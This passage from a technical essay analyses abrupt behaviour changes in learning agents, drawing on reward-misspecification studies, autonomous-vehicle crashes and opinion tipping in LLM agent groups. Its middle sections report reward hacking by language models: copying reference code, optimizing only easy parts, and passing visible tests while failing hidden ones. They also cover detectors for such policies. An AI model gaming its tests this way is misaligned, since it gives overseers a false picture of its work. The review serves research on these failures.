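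Both changes led to large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training distribution. Xu takes this as evidence that the map from rewards to policies is brittle.

The experiments are consistent with the theory, but they don't establish a discontinuity. Xu doesn't quantify the change to the safety reward, so readers can't tell how steeply behavior responded to it. To test for a jump, a researcher could make the change progressively smaller and check whether the difference in behavior shrinks too, and train several models with identical rewards to measure how much they differ by chance. Xu reports no such repeats and acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

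### Trained models as inexact optimizers

The theorems describe exactly optimal policies, but real training stops after a limited number of noisy steps, which limits what the theorems imply about trained models.

Suppose, as an idealization, that each training step adds the difference in value between B and A to the logarithm of B's odds, starting from equal odds. After t steps, the policy is a softmax with temperature 1/t. If B's value starts 0.01 below A's, raising it by 0.02 shifts B's probability from 47.5% to 52.5% after 10 steps, but from almost 0 to almost 1 after 1,000. Stopping training earlier therefore makes the switch from A to B more gradual. In practice, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, standard training routinely settles on a few of many comparably good outcomes.

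Xu responds to the objection that noise makes the problem worse. Training methods such as PPO estimate each update from a small random batch, which acts as a continual perturbation. Near a tie, this can keep the policy from settling and can make repeated runs end differently. Xu leaves a full analysis of the combined effect to future work. The same noise could also explain some of the difference between Model-1 and Model-2 in the perturbation experiments.

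Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence that noisy training flips actions. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, they measured how often the highest-valued action changed in agents learning Atari games. In a typical agent, it changed in about 10% of states after a single update. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. The rate was still about 5% late in training, when scores had stopped improving.

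Small gaps between action values partly caused the switching, which fell substantially under a training method that widens those gaps. The agents still played well, and the switching even helped them explore, so frequent switching need not harm performance on the measured reward.

### The treadmill

A change in the agent's ability can also flip the best plan. Ingebrand and colleagues describe an agent that can go up to a room worth 10 points or down to a room worth 1. A treadmill on the way up pushes the agent back, so the agent should go up if it is faster than the treadmill and down if it is slower. At most speeds, a small change in speed doesn't affect the best plan, but an agent that is barely faster than the treadmill has to switch plans if it slows down a little.

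Discounting moves the point where the agent switches plans but doesn't remove it. Suppose the treadmill is 2 m long, the agent can collect the 1 point immediately, and rewards lose 1% of their value per second. Going up is then worthwhile only if the crossing takes less than 229 seconds, so the agent has to be about 9 mm/s faster than the treadmill. At that threshold both plans are worth 1 point, so the agent's expected score changes continuously with its speed even though its route changes abruptly.

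Here the more capable agent does better by the designer's standards. If the 10 points did not accurately measure what the designer wanted, crossing the same threshold could make the result worse.

### Reward misspecification and model size

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do worse when they learn from a flawed reward. They trained agents on a proxy reward, a stand-in for the designer's goal, and scored them on the true reward. Their four environments were the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes.

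They varied capability in four ways:

- **Model size.** They changed the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment.
- **Training time.** In Riverraid, the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then fell as training continued.
- **Precision of actions.** In traffic, they rounded the car's acceleration more or less coarsely. Finer control left the proxy about the same and lowered the true reward.
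- **Quality of observations.** In the epidemic, more testing of the population left the proxy about the same and slightly lowered the true reward.

They tested nine proxies with models of different sizes. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of these the fall was sharp:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sharp fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
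| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
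| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The clearest behavioral switch occurred when models controlled an automated car merging onto a highway, with average velocity as the proxy reward. Smaller models merged and slowed the other cars a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left the passengers stuck.

An average-velocity proxy can favor stopping a car instead of letting it merge. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway at 20 m/s and one is waiting to merge. Stopping that car gives an average velocity of 19 m/s, so the preferred behavior flips at that speed. Merging is better if it slows all 20 cars to 19.1 m/s, but stopping is better if merging would slow them to 18.9 m/s. The proxy does not count the commuting time of the waiting passengers.

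In the epidemic task, larger models imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the true reward included a political cost for restricting people before they could see much illness. In the insulin task, the expected cost rose gradually with model size because larger models used much more insulin, though they reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

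Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt call the sharp falls phase transitions. Each point in their plots is a separately trained model, and the sizes span several orders of magnitude, so we can't tell from the plots whether a fall is a jump or a steep decline between two sizes. The change in behavior at the merge is still informative, because merging and refusing to merge are different strategies.

### Detecting the change

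Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also tested whether a detector could recognize bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy, usually from a smaller model, and had it classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. The benchmark contained 74 policies, 38 of them problematic.

The detectors measured how much a policy's action probabilities differed from the trusted policy's in the same situations. They used two standard distances, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger, and took either the mean over time or the range. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

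| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted reward | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, limited monitoring | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, velocity for commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

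Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. One likely reason is that a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better.

The F-1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad policies caught, are less impressive than they look. On the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824 at their best threshold, the same score they would get by flagging all ten policies.

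### Later evidence on capability

Recent work on language models supports the idea that behavior can switch as ability changes, though greater ability does not always make behavior worse. Much of this work is about reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Reward hacking can also precede wider misalignment, but this section is about when the hacking starts.

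A simple model explains why greater ability can make an agent switch either to exploits or away from them. Suppose an honest attempt earns the reward with probability p and an exploit earns it with probability q. The best strategy switches when p and q cross. Greater ability can raise q by making exploits easier to find, or raise p by making the real task easier.

*Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program instead of writing its own, apparently because it could rarely earn reward any other way. The team switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this, but still saw some reward hacking. The stronger model sometimes optimized only the easy parts of a program and left the slow part unchanged.

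*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested the role of reward from legitimate solutions more directly. Two small models had solved problems legitimately for a time before returning to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner, and sooner still as they lowered the limit from 50 to 10. With easier problems, one model solved them legitimately throughout, while the other, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking.

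*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that differs most from the 2022 pattern. It tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, using visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. No model eliminated the gap, and neither did more search. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

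Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it may be ordinary failure, since a weak model that isn't trying to game the tests can still write features that work separately but not together. They also mainly compared finished models, whereas Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained each agent on the flawed reward, so both results can be right.

Several experiments track training on a flawed reward over time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in most settings, hacking became visible after a particular training step, as the proxy reward kept rising while a cleaner measure of quality stalled or fell. The step varied widely with the type of flaw, and two settings showed no hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating began as the true reward leveled off in two models and as it fell in two others.

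Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt argued that such transitions give little warning, so extrapolating visible trends is not enough. *SimHack* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It uses reference training runs to learn how hacking develops, then simulates new runs before they happen. Its forecasts captured how the onset shifted with model size, learning rate, number of attempts and order of prompts. They also correctly ranked the training set-ups by how early hacking began, but did not reproduce every detail of the real runs. The method depends on reference runs that already show hacking, so it is less likely to help with an exploit that no earlier model has found.

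## Acting on the wrong mode

An agent can have a good policy for every mode and still fail because it misjudges which mode it is in. A driver who stays on the right after crossing into a country where traffic keeps left is correctly following the wrong country's rules. A language model makes a similar mistake if it treats a real task as a test.

A hidden mode is one that the agent's current observation does not reveal. For example, a thermostat reading of 20 degrees does not show whether the heater is on, so the agent has to work that out from something else, such as whether the temperature has been rising or falling.

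A regime change is a lasting switch in the rules of the environment, such as when a car runs onto black ice, and it often leaves the agent in a hidden mode. In gradual drift, the rules change only a little at each step, as when tires lose grip over two years of wear.

A change does more harm if it happens all at once than if it happens gradually. Suppose an agent tracks a quantity by averaging its latest measurements, each with a random error of standard deviation 1. If the quantity drifts by 0.001 per step, the most accurate average uses about the last 126 measurements. After 1,000 steps, the quantity has moved by 1, but this average is still typically off by only about 0.11. If the quantity instead moves by 1 in a single step, the same average is off by about 1 immediately afterwards and by about 0.5 after 63 steps.

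Whether a change counts as drift or a jump depends partly on the agent, just as a slow sensor can record a stiff impact as a jump. If a change takes five steps and the agent needs 18 to notice it, the agent cannot treat it as drift.

### The price of detecting a switch

An agent that reacts to every odd observation will often react to noise, and one that waits for more evidence reacts late. Suppose its observations are independent, with distribution p₀ in the old mode and p₁ in the new one. The standard way to detect the switch is a procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

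1. For each observation x, compute ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)). This number is positive if the new mode explains x better than the old one does.
2. Add it to a running total, and set the total back to zero whenever it becomes negative.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

In the old mode, the ratio p₁/p₀ averages exactly 1, so a total starting from zero at any given step has a chance of at most e⁻ʰ of ever reaching h. False alarms are therefore at least about eʰ steps apart on average, and an agent that can accept one every T steps can set h = ln T.

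In the new mode, the total rises by an average of D per step, where D is the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. D measures how much information each observation gives about the switch. The total therefore takes about this long to reach the threshold:

delay ≈ ln T / D

If the switch moves the average observation by d standard deviations and the noise is normally distributed, D = d²/2. For a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.5, or about 18 steps. A car that takes 10 observations a second and travels at 15 m/s covers about 28 m in that time.

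| Shift, in standard deviations | Time between false alarms | Delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 minutes (10,000 steps) | 5 steps | 7 m |
| 1 | 17 minutes | 18 steps | 28 m |
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 35 steps | 52 m |
| 0.5 | 17 minutes | 74 steps | 111 m |

Braking hard for no reason every 17 minutes would be intolerable, so the third row is closer to what a car needs. When the shift is one standard deviation, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds fewer than 5 steps to the delay. But halving the shift quadruples the delay.

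The formula slightly overstates CUSUM's threshold and delay. A more exact calculation for the 18-step case gives a threshold of about 7.4 and a delay of about 15 steps. Real sensors usually do worse, because successive readings share some of their errors and so provide less information than independent readings would. For example, a faster camera doesn't help much if glare spoils every frame.

Average scores can hide the delay. If the mode switches once every 1,000 steps, an agent with an 18-step delay acts on the right mode 98% of the time. Its mistakes all come just after a switch, when they may do the most harm.

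### Averaging over modes

The agent has to act without knowing the mode until it has enough evidence to identify it. It could average the actions that suit each mode, but this can be worse than guessing the mode.

Suppose the right position on the road is −1 in one mode and +1 in the other, and both modes are equally likely. Squared error favors the average, 0, as it does in behavior cloning. But if every miss has the same loss, say 1, driving at 0 always gives a loss of 1, while guessing −1 or +1 gives an average loss of 0.5. Traffic is closer to the equal-loss case, since a car in the middle of the road is in the way whichever side people drive on. In general, averaging beats guessing here only if halving the error more than halves the loss.

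It is often better to choose an action that is acceptable in both modes, such as slowing down. At 5 m/s, the agent travels 9 m during an 18-step delay instead of 28 m. Stopping can make sense even when danger is unlikely. If failing to stop is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the agent should stop once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%.

This works only if the cautious action is acceptable in both modes. Braking hard can cause a rear-end collision, and pulling over can be dangerous if someone is lying under the car.

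### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

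The software classified each object and predicted its path from its previous positions and the typical goal of its class. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its previous positions. In hybrid systems terms, each change of class was a mode switch with a reset that erased the object's history.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
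| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

A short history makes it hard to tell how an object is moving. If each position measurement is off by about 20 cm, two measurements 0.1 seconds apart give the object's speed to within about 2.8 m/s, twice walking pace. Measurements 2 seconds apart give it to within about 0.14 m/s.

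When the software finally recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, during which the car covered about 19 m. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. During the pause, the software was meant to verify the hazard while the human operator had a chance to take over.

By then, the software could no longer have prevented the crash within its braking limits. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, the car needed a little over 40 m to stop, so it had to start braking slightly more than 2 seconds before impact. The sensors had detected the woman more than 3 seconds before that deadline, but every path the software predicted for her in that time missed the car.

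Driving systems usually learn to classify objects from labeled examples, and a trained classifier may well keep changing its answer for a person walking beside a bicycle. But the rule that discarded her history, the pause, and the way the software handled pedestrians away from a crosswalk were all design choices. The software gave those pedestrians no explicit goal of crossing, and could predict that they would cross only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

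After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version also classified her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping her history would have helped by itself.

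The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticized Uber's safety culture.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

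The second movement followed from a mistake about what kind of collision had occurred. Cruise (2024) published a redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which describes how the car responded to a collision:

1. It registered a collision when its sensor signals passed a threshold.
2. It used the tracking data from just before the impact to decide whether the collision was at the front, the rear or a side.
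3. It estimated the severity from the location of the impact, the type of object and other variables.
4. It chose a maneuver to match. A frontal collision with the pedestrian would have led to an emergency stop, but a side collision led it to pull over in the outermost lane.

Just before impact, the laser sensors that tracked objects could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The car therefore located her at its side and started to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the car did not register this, so it began moving again.

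Object classification, which caused so much trouble in Tempe, made no difference to the pull-over here. Exponent points out that the collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The error was in the woman's estimated position, and it led the rules to select a completely different maneuver. A small position error near the boundary between "front" and "side" can change the maneuver even if the estimate itself changes smoothly.

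The main learned part that Exponent identifies is a deep learning model that predicted where people and vehicles would go. This model is more relevant to the first impact than to the dragging. The software checked whether the pedestrian or the other car might cross the automated vehicle's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the robotaxi behaved as if it had "forgotten" a pedestrian it had been tracking until moments before. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote assistance staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their approval to move.

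The formula for detection delay supports this. At 15 m/s, a car travels 28 m during a delay of 18 steps, but a stationary car covers no distance while it gathers evidence. Waiting in a traffic lane carries some risk, but much less than driving on with a person under the car. A fault check finally stopped the car because its wheels were no longer turning at consistent speeds as her body resisted the motion. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

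There is more disagreement about whether the car should have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculates that the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, and thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car's cameras had recorded the first collision about two seconds earlier, and that a safe system should treat such an event as a warning.

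Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving system. It says the updated software would have kept the car stationary, and estimates that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, 2025

A car can also recognize the local mode correctly but miss a wider one. On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected 130,000 customers at its peak put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described driverless Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

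Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But they sometimes request confirmation before crossing, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and instructed the cars to park.

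Such a backlog can appear abruptly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, nearly every car gets a quick reply. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting for up to 15 minutes each. The procedure fails at the higher rate even though each car follows the same rules as before.

Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This makes statistical sense because a car's report of a dark signal is more likely to be right during a power cut. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and the car mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. A report of a dark signal is right only about 9% of the time, so asking for confirmation is reasonable. If a third of the signals are out, the same report is right 99.8% of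 the time, and asking mostly wastes time.

Waymo designed both the four-way-stop rule and the confirmation requests. It says it introduced the requests out of caution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale. In its account, Waymo doesn't blame a learned component for misreading the lights.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

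### Closed roads and hand signals in 2026

In 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with modes that apply to one stretch of road. In June, the company recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that several cases occurred in San Francisco and Phoenix and that the software could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures.

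The problem persisted at the end of November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports two recalls that covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them to with hand signals.

A closed lane can look different from an open one only by a sign or a few cones, yet the right action is the opposite. A police officer's raised hand similarly overrides a green light. A system that generalizes from similar scenes will tend to keep driving in both cases, although we can't tell from the incident counts alone whether these cars missed the signs or applied the wrong rule to them.

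### Training on varied conditions

A common solution is to train the agent on enough different conditions that it can cope with all of them. Engineers who train robots in simulation, for example, often vary the friction, weight or motor strength between trials, a method called domain randomization. This removes the problem only if one policy can work in every mode.

Suppose an agent tries to keep an error x near zero. Its action is u, and the error at the next step is ax + u plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where a depends on the hidden mode. If the agent always uses u = −kx, each step multiplies the old error by a − k, so the error stays under control only if a − k is between −1 and 1 in every mode.

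If a can be 0.5 or 1.3, choosing k = 0.9 gives multipliers of −0.4 and 0.4. The typical error is then 1.09, compared with 1 for an agent that always knows the mode. An abrupt switch therefore does almost no harm, and the agent doesn't need to detect it.

If a can be 2 or −2, no single k works for both signs, as in the unknown-sign system of Simchowitz and colleagues. More training on both modes therefore cannot help.

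An agent with memory can do better by working out the mode from what has just happened. Suppose a = 2 and the agent is using the right correction, so its typical error is 1. Then a switches to −2. The table gives the typical error after each number of steps the agent takes with the old correction.

| Steps after the switch | Changes correction after 1 step | Changes after 2 steps | Never changes |
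|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 66 |

Here the switch is easy to detect because the wrong correction has a large effect. The information from one step is 8x² on average, or about 8 when the error is 1. A detector that allows one false alarm per 10,000 steps needs a total of about 9, so it usually raises the alarm after one or two steps. But if the error is only 0.1 at the switch, the next step gives just 0.08. An agent that controls the system very well therefore gets little evidence about which mode it is in.

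Training on varied conditions can teach an agent with a memory to detect mode switches well, but it can't remove the delay, because the agent has to observe the effects of a switch before it can respond.

The training also has to include the mode in question. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. The company estimated that such a collision happens once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so one would expect between 0.05 and 0.5 of them in that distance. Ordinary driving data would probably have contained none. A simulator can produce thousands, but only if someone has thought to simulate the situation.

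Even familiar conditions can be misleading when they occur at a different scale. Waymo had more than 100 million miles of driverless experience, and it says its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller power cuts. The cars would have learned from those how to cross a dark junction, but power cuts that small would not have produced the flood of requests that slowed the cars in December.

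## Tipping points among interacting agents

During the San Francisco power cut, many of the obstacles in front of Waymo's cars were other Waymo cars. An agent's environment often includes other agents, such as rival trading programs or language models working on a shared task. It can change abruptly even if no agent changes its rule, because each agent responds to what the others do. To an agent in the group, this looks like a regime change with no outside cause.

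### The mean-field model

Suppose each of many agents holds opinion A or opinion B. Let m be the share holding A minus the share holding B, so m is 1 if everyone holds A, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone holds B. The agents take turns choosing again, and each picks A with probability

½[1 + tanh(Km)]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and K measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. Physicists call this a mean-field model, because each agent responds only to the group's average. A very large group settles where the average opinion reproduces itself:

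m = tanh(Km)

An even split, m = 0, always solves this equation, but the group may not stay there. A small imbalance m leads to new choices with an imbalance of about Km, so the imbalance dies out if K is below 1. If K is above 1, it grows until the flattening of tanh stops it.

| K | Settled value of m | Size of the larger camp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.01 | ±0.17 | 59% |
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 75% |
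| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 93% |

Individual agents behave almost the same in the first and third rows. An agent facing a 60% majority joins it with probability 58.9% when K is 0.9 and 60.8% when K is 1.1. The majority therefore shrinks slightly in the first case and grows slightly in the second, and these changes accumulate over repeated updates.

This is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, with the size of m as its order parameter. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, apply the model to language models and note that the same equation describes a simple magnet. Just above K = 1, the size of m is about √(3(K − 1)), so it rises continuously from zero, with infinite slope at K = 1.

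K can depend on how strongly the agents are coupled as well as on their rule. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a 2026 paper that applies the same equation to debating models, treats K as the product of how decisively agents respond and how strongly they are coupled. Coupling the same agents more strongly can therefore take a group past the transition.

### Outside pushes and committed minorities

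A sudden jump appears when something favors one opinion. Let h be the strength of a push toward A, which may come from outside or from a bias that all the agents share:

m = tanh(K(m + h))

If K is 0.9, m responds steeply but continuously to h. If K is above 1, a group settled on B resists the push until h reaches

√(1 − 1/K) − artanh(√(1 − 1/K))/K

For K = 1.5, this threshold is 0.138. As the push grows toward it, support for A rises gradually from 7% to 21%, then jumps to 96% at the threshold. Like the thermostat, the group shows hysteresis. Removing the push lowers support only to 93%, and the group returns to B only after an opposite push of 0.138.

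Each agent's rule stays smooth. When K is 1.5, an agent's probability of choosing A has a Lipschitz constant of 0.75 with respect to the push. The discontinuity is in the opinion the whole group settles on.

Committed agents, which never change their opinion, can also tip the group. In a large group with K = 1.5, no bias and a settled majority for B, adding 9 committed supporters of A for every 100 ordinary agents raises support for A among the ordinary agents from 7% to 18%. Adding 10 instead raises it to 93%, where it stays even if the committed agents leave. Researchers call the smallest share of committed agents that overturns a majority the critical mass.

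### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models form conventions and how many committed agents it takes to overturn one. They used the naming game, which works as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice.
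2. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ.
3. Each agent sees a record of its own recent interactions, usually the last five, before it chooses again.

The instructions never mention a wider group, so nothing rewards agreement beyond the pair. Yet groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a single letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents. Groups of Llama 2 agents took longer, and groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

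The researchers then reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier interactions showed no statistically significant preference, but the groups mostly settled on M:

| Model | Runs ending on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
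| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The collective bias comes from how agents respond to their early interactions. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in its memory, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Interaction creates these mixed memories, and a small asymmetry in how agents respond to them pushes the group toward M. The evidence is weakest for Claude, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

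The critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2% to 67%, so at the upper end they were a clear majority. A group of Llama 3.1 agents that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% in an experiment with human groups.

These figures are coarse, since one agent is 4% of a group of 24. Most of the groups also had only 30 rounds in which to switch, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

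### Thresholds measured in 2026

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the mean-field model. The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. They put agents without memory in groups of 50, then repeatedly picked one, showed it the opinions of the other 49, and asked which opinion it supported. The probability of each answer closely followed the tanh rule for almost all models and pairs, which gave the researchers a K and an h for each combination.

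The threshold formula predicts that a group can stay on the opinion its agents' own bias opposes if K is above 1 and the bias is weaker than the threshold. More than 60% of the pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested the prediction on 20 pairs per model, with 10 runs per pair, by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavored opinion. The formula correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed on that opinion from those for which they returned to the favored one.

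They also added committed agents and later removed them. On one question about gender and biological sex, 35 committed agents permanently tipped a group of 50. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect, because the other agents' bias was too strong. For some pairs, a committed group of less than 10% was enough.

Gradually raising and lowering the number of committed agents produced the expected hysteresis loop. Part of that loop may be due to delay, because the group had only 50 update steps to adjust to each level. If each step updated one agent, as in the main simulations, the average agent chose only once at each level. The opinions that persisted after the committed agents left are stronger evidence of hysteresis.

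"Misalignment" here means only that the group holds the opinion its agents' bias opposes. For cats and dogs, neither outcome is a safety failure.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured how the critical mass depends on which two conventions are competing. Their agents played the naming game with eight words for emotions, and they tested every pair in both directions for four open models. In a large group of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% could replace "sadness" with "joy", but reversing the change took more than 63%. Between "joy" and "anger", the thresholds were 21% one way and 29% the other. A convention that resists one rival can therefore be vulnerable to another, and it may also be replaced in stages, through an intermediate convention.

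Thresholds also depend on who interacts with whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks and measured the critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention in at least half of 200 runs. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were the most connected ones, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were the least connected.

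The three numbers differ less than they seem to. An average agent in this network has 8.6 links, while the best-connected few percent have about 50 each and the least connected have about 4. As a result, the committed agents account for roughly a sixth of all interactions in all three cases. For most models, the networked groups were easier to tip than groups in which any two agents could meet.

### Finite groups and shared biases

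Strictly speaking, a finite group has no phase transition. In an infinite group, the order parameter is exactly zero up to K = 1. In a group of 50 that follows the tanh rule, chance alone produces a typical imbalance of about 0.3 at K = 0.9, which rises smoothly to about 0.5 at K = 1.1. With 10,000 agents, the typical imbalance at K = 0.9 is about 0.03, so the bend at K = 1 is much sharper. A small group can also switch majorities by chance, below the threshold for tipping.

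Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) observed the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents chose the favored word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. For another model and word pair, chance still affected the outcome in groups of about 10,000. A test on ten agents may therefore miss a bias that is certain to appear in ten thousand.

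The "critical group size" in the 2024 study by De Marzo and colleagues is a different kind of threshold from the transition at K = 1. It is the size beyond which a group is unlikely to become unanimous in a reasonable time. They found that K usually falls as the group grows, and they estimated the critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. At 30 agents, their criterion requires a K of about 1.7, and a large group with that K already has a 96% majority.

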